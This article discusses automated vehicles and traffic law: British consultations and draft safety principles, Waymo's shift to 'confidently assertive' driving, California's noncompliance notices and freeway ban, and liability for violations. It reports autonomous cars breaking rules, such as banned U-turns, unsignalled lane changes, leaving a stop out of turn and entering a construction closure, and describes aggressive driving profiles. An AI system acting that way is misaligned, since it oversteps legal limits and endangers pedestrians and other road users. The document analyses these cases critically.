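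A car doing 40 mph on a motorway is probably a hazard, but a car driving at the limit seldom differs so much from the traffic around it. On British motorways, 56% of free-flowing cars keep to the 70 mph limit. The argument for matching the speed of traffic also weakens as more cars obey the limit. On a street with one lane in each direction, one law-abiding car holds everyone behind it to the limit, which lowers both the average speed and the spread of speeds.

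### How British public bodies have framed the question

In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, asked the public whether developers should program an automated car to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an emergency vehicle pass or to keep traffic flowing. They also asked whether it should ever exceed the speed limit "within current accepted tolerances", and whether it could edge through pedestrians even if this gave someone who did not move some chance of injury.

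Opinion was divided even where breaking the law seemed easiest to justify. IAM RoadSmart's *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019) reports that 56% of respondents accepted mounting the pavement to make way for emergency vehicles and 52% accepted it to avoid an accident. Most rejected edging through pedestrians, though a few thought a car would struggle to make progress without posing a small but credible threat. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety was stricter, starting from the principle that automated vehicles should comply with traffic laws (Norbury, *Response to the Law Commissions 'joint preliminary consultation paper' on Automated Vehicles*).

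An end-to-end car could learn to mount pavements from recordings without anyone deciding that it should, whereas the commissions assumed in their questions that somebody programs the exception. They came closer to this problem when they asked whether anyone should audit training data, although their concern was bias between groups of people. According to the Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses, Wayve argued that auditing the data alone would give an incomplete view, and the law firm Mills & Reeve preferred testing the finished system. A regulator checking for inherited habits would need to audit the data and test the system, since only the recordings can show whether the car's violations match those of the drivers it learned from.

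Another respondent, Transport Systems Catapult, feared that manufacturers would compete on driving ethics, for instance by "cutting in more aggressively to save time". Tesla's Mad Max profile, released years later, looks much like what the organisation feared.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 set a general standard instead of settling each case. Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, the benchmark British law also uses to judge people's driving. The Department for Transport says this is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes careless, distracted and drunk drivers. A policy that faithfully copied average drivers would therefore probably fail it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete test for automated lane keeping, which would define a careful and competent driver as one good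 enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The first of the department's draft safety principles, published for consultation in June 2026, would require self-driving vehicles to comply with traffic laws, speed limits, signs and road markings, with no exception for speeding to keep up with traffic. The fifth calls for predictable behaviour, which it defines as driving in a way others understand and signalling clearly, not as copying what other drivers do. A car can pass the stopped lorry legally, since the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear.

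Under the tenth principle, the most relevant to imitation, human drivers whose data is used to judge a vehicle's safety should be unimpaired and undistracted, and should "follow traffic rules". As drafted, this seems to cover evidence of safety but not necessarily training data. If the final version did cover training data, developers would have to show that the drivers they chose obeyed the law, which no company has yet done publicly. The principles apply only to vehicles that drive themselves, so they would not cover a supervised system such as FSD.

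### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo's cars were known for being too polite until 2025, when people in San Francisco began to notice a change. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes one that left a four-way stop at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. In September, police in San Bruno saw another make a U-turn despite a sign forbidding it.

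Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He added that road rules can conflict, since a driver should neither cross a double yellow line nor obstruct traffic. Waymo's cars now go round a stopped delivery truck, as a person would.

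That example justifies one kind of departure, and most of the incidents Bindley reports are of other kinds. A car doesn't need to skip a turn signal or make a banned U-turn to avoid blocking the road. Ludwick would not discuss specific incidents, so they may have been unintended faults. One resident heard from a friend that a Waymo had made a rolling stop, but the company says it designs its cars to stop fully, and a second-hand story is weak evidence against that.

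The change is also not good evidence of inherited habits. Waymo's system does not rely on imitation alone, and the company described the new style as intentional. Bindley's article does not explain how Waymo changed the style. Engineers could have changed rewards, rules or the choice of human examples, and only the last would involve copying people.

A frequent passenger was pleased that the cars now handled downtown as well as an Uber driver, but a pedestrian was alarmed when one began accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Waymo reports that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 100 million driverless miles in five cities. Many of those miles came before the cars became more assertive, so the figure can't show whether assertiveness made them safer or less safe.

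### Who answers for a violation

When a Tesla runs a stop sign under supervised self-driving, the person at the wheel gets the ticket, whether the car learned the habit from human drivers, followed a setting or misread the sign. If the car learned the habit, the driver pays for something Tesla could have corrected in training, and Tesla pays nothing unless a regulator or a court intervenes.

Until this summer, California police could issue traffic citations only to a licensed human behind the wheel (newmobility.news, *No driver, no excuse*, 2026), so they had nobody to ticket in a driverless car. The officers in San Bruno could only talk through the car's speaker to a Waymo employee, who apologised and promised to look into the U-turn.

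Since 1 July 2026, an officer in California who sees a violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles sets out the procedure in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative. The manufacturer must forward it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer saw a risk of injury. A manufacturer that fails to forward a notice can lose its permit.

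newmobility.news calls these notices fines, but the California State Assembly's paper says that they carry no specified penalty. It also points out that police need not send the department a copy, so the system depends on companies reporting themselves. A human driver who collects enough tickets loses their licence automatically, whereas the department decides case by case. It has said that it will investigate each notice and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026).

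The investigation could help identify causes. The department may ask for video, the car's speed and acceleration, and its steering and braking commands. For a rolling stop, this data would show how fast the car crossed the line, but not whether it had learned to roll through stops from people.

Permit restrictions can hurt a company far more than a fine. Under rules adopted in April 2026, the department can shrink a fleet, limit its area or hours, or require a person in the car. On 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series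 Of Incidents*). Rolling stops at empty junctions are unlikely to bring such a penalty, however many the fleet makes, unless officers see them and write notices.

Britain plans to move responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat while an approved self-driving system is in control. RAC's *Could self driving cars spell the end for speeding tickets* explains that, under the Law Commissions' proposals, prosecutors could not charge that person with speeding. The draft safety principles make the company behind the system responsible for compliance, so the company that chose which drivers to copy would also be responsible for what the car learned from them.
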